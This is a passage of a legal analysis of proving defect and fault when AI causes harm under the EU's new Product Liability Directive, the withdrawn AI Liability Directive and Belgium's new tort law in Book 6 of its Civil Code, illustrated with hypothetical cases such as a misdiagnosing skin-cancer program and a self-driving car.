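Her best chance is probably Article 10(4), which was written for technically complex cases. It applies if, even after disclosure, she would have excessive difficulty proving the defect, the causal link or both. She then has to show only that what she cannot prove is likely. According to the directive's preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The 2022 proposal would also have required her to show that the product contributed to the damage, but the EU legislators dropped that condition.

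Even under Article 10(4), though, the vague test of defect still applies. To show that the program was *likely* defective, she has to show that it was likely less safe than people may expect, and the court must decide what they may expect. If she has dark skin and the disclosed results show that the program misses thirty in a hundred melanomas on dark skin, she has a strong case. If it outperforms dermatologists on patients like her, the judge may well conclude that she was just unlucky, and the presumption will not arise.

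The producer can contest the claim at each stage. It can deny that she faces excessive difficulties, perhaps because the disclosed test results are clear enough for an ordinary expert to assess. It can rebut a presumption of defect by showing that the program met a suitable standard for her type of skin, or a presumption of causation by showing that the doctor never looked at the program's result. The state-of-the-art defence remains available under Article 11, although member states may restrict it.

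Blaming the doctor would help the producer less, because the producer still owes the patient full compensation if a defect and the doctor's carelessness together caused the harm. The producer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after sale if it came from an update or learning that remained under the producer's control.

De Bruyne and Ooms doubt that courts in different countries will apply these rules in the same way. National judges must decide what is "necessary", "proportionate" or "likely", and they will tend to draw on their own legal traditions. The outcome for the mole patient could depend on the judge. A judge who orders broad disclosure might uncover the poor results on dark skin, while one who accepts a two-page summary of average accuracy would not.

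### Belgium and the December 2026 deadline

The new directive took effect on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. As of 5 December 2026, Belgium does not appear to have done so. The cabinet approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July and sent it to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, according to news.belgium's *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité* (2026).

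The draft transposes only part of the directive. It amends the Civil Code and adds Article 877/1 to the Judicial Code. The new article will presumably contain the new disclosure duty, because it is next to the existing rule on when a judge can order someone to produce a document.

After the Council of State's opinion, the bill still had to go through the Chamber of Representatives and appear in the official gazette. In August, Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026), in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive*, saw no sign that Belgium would miss the deadline, though they noted that Germany and the Netherlands already had bills before parliament. The bill is not on the provisional cabinet agenda (news.belgium, *Agenda van de ministerraad van 4 december 2026*, 2026), but this proves little because a bill already before parliament would not need to be there.

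According to ALTIUS's *The new Product Liability Directive*, the new rules cover products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, which Belgium has moved into Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of its Civil Code. If the clinic installed its program in 2025, the patient would therefore normally have to rely on the old rules, even if the misdiagnosis happened in 2028. The new rules may apply, however, if an update or continued learning substantially modifies the program after the cutoff, because under the directive's preamble a product modified in this way counts as newly available.

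If Belgium transposes the directive late, someone harmed by a newer product can't simply rely on it against a private company, because directives bind states. Belgian judges would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. That may work for some questions of evidence, but it is hard to read "tangible" as including a program that runs in the cloud. The injured person might then have to seek compensation from the Belgian state for the delay.

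## Work on proving fault when AI causes harm

Product liability does not help every victim. A hospital may harm a patient by running a good diagnostic program on blurred photographs, but the hospital did not make the program. Nor does the new PLD compensate discrimination, such as when an employer's recruitment software rejects a woman because of her sex. These victims normally have to prove that somebody was at fault, mostly under national law.

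In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) to make it easier to prove fault when AI causes harm, and also to reassure business. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a survey of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so. Liability was the external obstacle they named most often, cited by 43% of them.

Three weeks after the proposal, De Bruyne, Orian Dheu and Charlotte Ducuing published a working paper on it, followed by a journal article. In *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (2023), they welcomed the AILD and the plan to revise the PLD, but found many terms unclear and the fault rules hard to interpret. They also objected to making the PLD cover every liability problem with AI, because the word "product" would lose its meaning.

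*Voorstel Richtlijn AI-aansprakelijkheid* (Schollaert and De Bruyne, 2023) examined how the proposed AI Liability Directive would fit into Belgian law. De Bruyne's 2025 chapter with Wannes Ooms, which grew out of Leuven's summer school, explained the main problems to non-lawyers. The EU never adopted the directive, but the questions De Bruyne raised about fault remain relevant because they now fall under national law alone.

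### How the directive would have worked

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian because its developer trained the software carelessly. To win a fault-based claim against the developer, the pedestrian has to prove that the training was careless, that it made the car run the light, and that running the light caused her injury. The last step is easy, but the second may be close to impossible, because she would have to explain why a neural network behaved as it did in that instance.

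The AILD offered her two kinds of help. The first was access to evidence, at least if the AI system counted as high-risk under the AI Act. Before suing, she had to ask the developer for the evidence. If it refused, she could go to court with enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court could order disclosure. If she had already sued, she had to show only that she had made reasonable attempts to get the evidence from the developer. The court had to observe the same limits as under the new PLD. According to cep's *AI Liability*, the preamble added that the court should seek evidence from people outside the lawsuit only if the defendant could not supply it.

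If the developer ignored the order, the court would presume that the developer had breached the duty the evidence concerned, though the developer could try to disprove this. The presumption would not arise if the developer had only refused her private request, or if someone other than the defendant ignored the order.

Schollaert and De Bruyne saw two weaknesses here. A strict judge could demand so many facts before ordering disclosure that the burden of proof would fall back on the victim. And a victim who receives the evidence still has to understand it, which is difficult when it consists of training data and system logs.

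The second kind of help was a rebuttable presumption that the developer's fault had caused the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. It had three conditions:

- The pedestrian had to prove the developer's fault, unless the court already presumed it because the developer had ignored a disclosure order. The developer must have breached a duty directly intended to protect against the harm she suffered.
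- It had to be reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output. Careless training would qualify, but failing to file a document with an authority would not.
- She had to prove that the output, in this case driving through the red light, caused her injury.

If the defendant ignored a disclosure order, the court could therefore presume fault and then causation. Without such an order, she would still have to prove that the training was careless, and the AILD did little to help her.

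The presumption also had limits. Against the provider of a high-risk system, it applied only if the provider had breached certain duties in the AI Act, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For other systems, the court first had to find that proving causation would be excessively difficult for the victim. Private users had more protection. The host with the robot lawnmower would face the presumption only after materially interfering with the mower's operation, or failing to set the conditions for its use when required and able to do so. An example is running the mower on a gravel path, where it shoots a stone at a passer-by.

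A defendant could avoid the presumption in a high-risk case by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. The defendant could also rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that properly trained software would have run the same red light.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, pointed out that professional users of AI could rebut the presumption too easily. Philipp Hacker is a German law professor at the European New School of Digital Studies, where De Bruyne has held a fellowship. A hospital, for example, may have a duty to monitor a program and switch it off when its results become dangerous. It usually breaches this duty after the program has produced a bad result, so it can truthfully say that better monitoring would not have changed that result. To be useful, the presumption would have had to link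 the hospital's fault to the patient's injury, but the AILD linked it only to the program's output.

### Why "duty of care" fits Belgian law badly

The AILD left the definition of fault to national law but also described fault as the breach of a "duty of care". It defined this duty as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law", to avoid damage to legally recognised interests. This creates a difficulty for Belgian law, which has no such concept.

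It instead distinguishes the two kinds of fault in the lawnmower example, breaking a specific rule and falling short of a general standard of care. If a provider sets up no risk-management system for a high-risk AI system, it breaks a specific rule in the AI Act, and a victim does not also have to prove carelessness in court. If no specific rule applies, the victim has to show what a careful provider would have done differently. The name "duty of care" suggests the general standard, while the AILD's definition reads more like a specific rule. Schollaert and De Bruyne concluded that it probably covered both.

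They also worried about the phrase "to avoid damage". Many Belgian scholars regard the general standard as a yardstick that a judge applies after harm occurs, not as a prior duty to prevent it. Read literally, the phrase might therefore have excluded ordinary carelessness from the AILD. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since the preamble mentioned how a reasonable person should act, but the authors sensibly proposed deleting the phrase anyway.

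The requirement that harm be foreseeable, which in Belgium applies to breaches of the general standard, is a more serious problem for AI. De Bruyne and Ooms noted that the AILD did not explain whether its duty of care included this requirement. The provider of a system that keeps learning could argue that nobody could have predicted the system's behaviour, and the outcome might depend on whether national law allowed that argument.

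Until 2025, a finding of fault under Belgian law also required the person to be blameworthy, which meant that they had acted freely and were capable of controlling their conduct and judging its consequences. Someone with a severe mental disability might therefore use an AI system dangerously without being at fault. The AILD did not settle whether a court should presume only wrongful conduct or also blameworthiness.

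The AILD also required the broken rule to protect against the harm that the victim suffered. Dutch law has a similar requirement, which defeated the dredging company's claim over the *Linda*. Belgian scholars largely reject it, and in January 2022 the Court of Cassation confirmed that a breach of a statute or regulation counts as a fault whatever harm the rule was meant to prevent. The AILD would have introduced the Dutch idea into Belgium, but only for this presumption. If a user ignored safety instructions written to protect people and the machine killed a dog, the judge would have to decide whether those instructions also protect pets, which their author may never have considered.

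### Why courts would diverge

De Bruyne expected the AILD, like the new PLD, to lead to different results in different countries, partly because of these national concepts. Its vague terms would add to the differences, since judges would have to decide when an influence was "reasonably likely" and when difficulty of proof became "excessive". The AILD also set only a minimum, so states could give victims more help. The pedestrian might get the presumption in Amsterdam but not in Antwerp, even if both cars used the same software.

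De Bruyne and Ooms say that such differences may make interesting case studies but do little for legal certainty. Flexible terms do help each country fit the directive into its own tort law, and the EU Court of Justice can settle disagreements over time. But that may take decades, as the long uncertainty over software under the 1985 directive shows.

### The icy road

The AILD did not cover harm that followed from a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. Schollaert and De Bruyne illustrate this with a car that uses AI to tell its driver whether the road is frozen. The system wrongly reports a dry, ice-free road, the driver does not slow down, and the car skids into a group of cyclists.

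The Commission excluded such cases on the grounds that the harm can be traced to a human choice, so AI makes causation no harder to prove. Schollaert and De Bruyne wanted the directive to cover both kinds of case. They argued that bad advice can cause very serious harm, and that drivers would have less reason to question the AI's advice if they knew the directive did not apply to them. Hacker had similarly warned that the exclusion could encourage people to follow such advice blindly.

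Their point about incentives is a little weak for drivers, few of whom would have known what the AILD covered. It works better for a hospital or a bank with a legal department. The Commission's argument is also fairly convincing for a claim against the driver, because the cyclists would not need to examine a neural network to show that he was going too fast. Simply extending the presumption to him would not have helped the cyclists much, because it linked a defendant's fault to the AI's output, and he made his mistake after that output.

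The exclusion would have mattered more in a claim against the company that built the warning system. The cyclists would have to prove that careless training or testing made the system report a dry road. That is as hard as proving why a self-driving car ran a red light, and the driver's later decision does not make it easier. On this point Schollaert and De Bruyne were right to want the exclusion removed.

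### Too little or too much?

Hacker thought the Commission had been "half-hearted" because it relied on disclosure and a few narrow presumptions. He wanted one regulation with the same rules everywhere instead of two poorly coordinated directives. He also proposed strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. He suggested only rebuttable presumptions for systems such as credit scoring, because lenders use them to turn some people down.

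De Bruyne shared many of Hacker's criticisms, but he and Schollaert mostly suggested changes to the directive's text. Hacker's proposed regulation would have removed much of the divergence that worried De Bruyne, since courts would no longer have to fit a directive into 27 different national laws on fault. But it would also have replaced far more of the national tort law that the Commission was trying to respect.

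Other critics called the AILD premature or superfluous. It was arguably premature because it relied on duties in the AI Act, which only entered into force in August 2024, with most duties due to apply later. The new PLD was not due to apply until December 2026. The EU could have waited to see which victims these two laws left without a remedy.

Schollaert and De Bruyne's own article offers some support for the view that the AILD was superfluous in Belgium. A Belgian judge can already reverse the burden of proof in exceptional circumstances if the normal rule would be manifestly unreasonable. The judge must first have ordered every useful investigation without finding enough evidence. In November 2021 an Antwerp court used this power to presume that a hospital was at fault after a patient caught an infection there. Schollaert and De Bruyne thought a judge could do the same for a victim of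 AI, and recommended building the AILD's presumption of fault into this rule.

But a victim cannot know in advance whether a judge will consider her case exceptional, so suing is a financial risk. The PLD doesn't fill the whole gap either, because it does not cover claims like that of the woman the recruitment software rejected.

### After the withdrawal

In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the AILD because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so. DDG, a French law firm, links the decision to a wider shift in EU policy, from compensating people after harm to making companies comply with safety rules beforehand. DDG draws on a July 2025 study for the European Parliament by Andrea Bertolini, with whom De Bruyne taught liability in Brussels in January 2025.

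De Bruyne and Ooms's chapter came out at almost the same time as the announcement and treats the AILD as a pending proposal. Its claim that national law remains the most important source for AI liability became even more accurate once the Commission gave up on the directive. Schollaert has continued to work on Belgian law. His *Zaakaansprakelijkheid en artificiële intelligentie (AI) in het Belgisch recht* (2026) is about AI and liability for defective things. Under this form of liability, the person in control of a thing must pay for harm its defect causes, even if that person was not at fault.

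Belgium's first new tort law in more than two hundred years, Book 6 of the new Civil Code, meanwhile took effect on 1 January 2025 (De Rey, 2025, *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law*). Book 6 and the general rules on evidence govern fault-based claims over AI.

The new code's definition of fault no longer mentions blameworthiness, which removes part of De Bruyne's objection about it. The Belgian scholar Marc Kruithof argues that little has changed, because a defendant can still escape liability if complying with a rule was impossible. The person supervising a self-driving car that suddenly runs a red light, for example, might use this defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the violation.

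Foreseeability is still part of the test for carelessness. Book 6 lists it with other factors, including the cost of preventing the harm, the state of technology and good professional practice. The cost of prevention is probably decisive for the driver on the icy road. Slowing down would have delayed him a few minutes, so a court could easily find him careless for trusting the dashboard. Foreseeability is harder to judge for the developer of a learning system. The developer may not have foreseen this particular error but knew that the system could behave unpredictably, and a court could hold that this was enough.

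The two Belgian types of fault also remain, and the AI Act's rules do not always fall clearly under either. For example, the Act requires professional users of high-risk systems to take "appropriate" measures to follow the instructions. A court can only decide what is appropriate by asking what a careful user would have done. Complying with the Act also does not guarantee that a company is free of fault. The Court of Cassation has held that railway companies must take due care at unguarded level crossings even when they follow all the regulations.

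Book 6 is more favourable to victims on causation. If a court cannot tell whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault, the victim can receive compensation in proportion to the likelihood that the fault caused it. If the pedestrian lost €50,000 and there is a 60% chance that proper training would have prevented the accident, she can receive €30,000. Under the AILD, she would have received the full amount if the developer could not rebut the presumption, and possibly nothing if it could. A similar rule in Book 6 applies when several parties, such as the sensor supplier and the software developer, each created the risk but nobody can prove which of them caused the harm.

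But she still has to prove that the training was careless, and without the AILD's disclosure rules she depends on general Belgian procedure to obtain the evidence. Book 6 also cannot resolve De Bruyne's concern that victims in different countries will fare differently. With the AILD gone, the EU has no common rules on proving fault when AI causes harm.

### The remedies he favours

De Bruyne and Ooms want judges, especially those who hear tort cases, to know enough about digital technology to understand how AI works and what risks it creates. A judge with that knowledge could order the right test results and notice when a company has handed over the wrong ones. Training would do less to reduce differences between national courts, because a Belgian and a Dutch judge may understand a neural network equally well and still disagree about whether a safety rule has to protect the particular victim.

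They also recommend that lawyers work with people from other disciplines, for instance through policy prototyping, which means trying out a rule in practice before it becomes final. In January 2024, Ooms and two colleagues at the Knowledge Centre for Data & Society published a policy prototyping exercise on the AI Act's transparency requirements.

The same method could work for liability rules. Before the EU adopts another directive on fault, judges from several countries could decide the same invented case about the pedestrian. If the Belgian judge orders the developer to disclose ten documents and the Dutch judge orders two, the drafters will know that "proportionate" needs a clearer definition.
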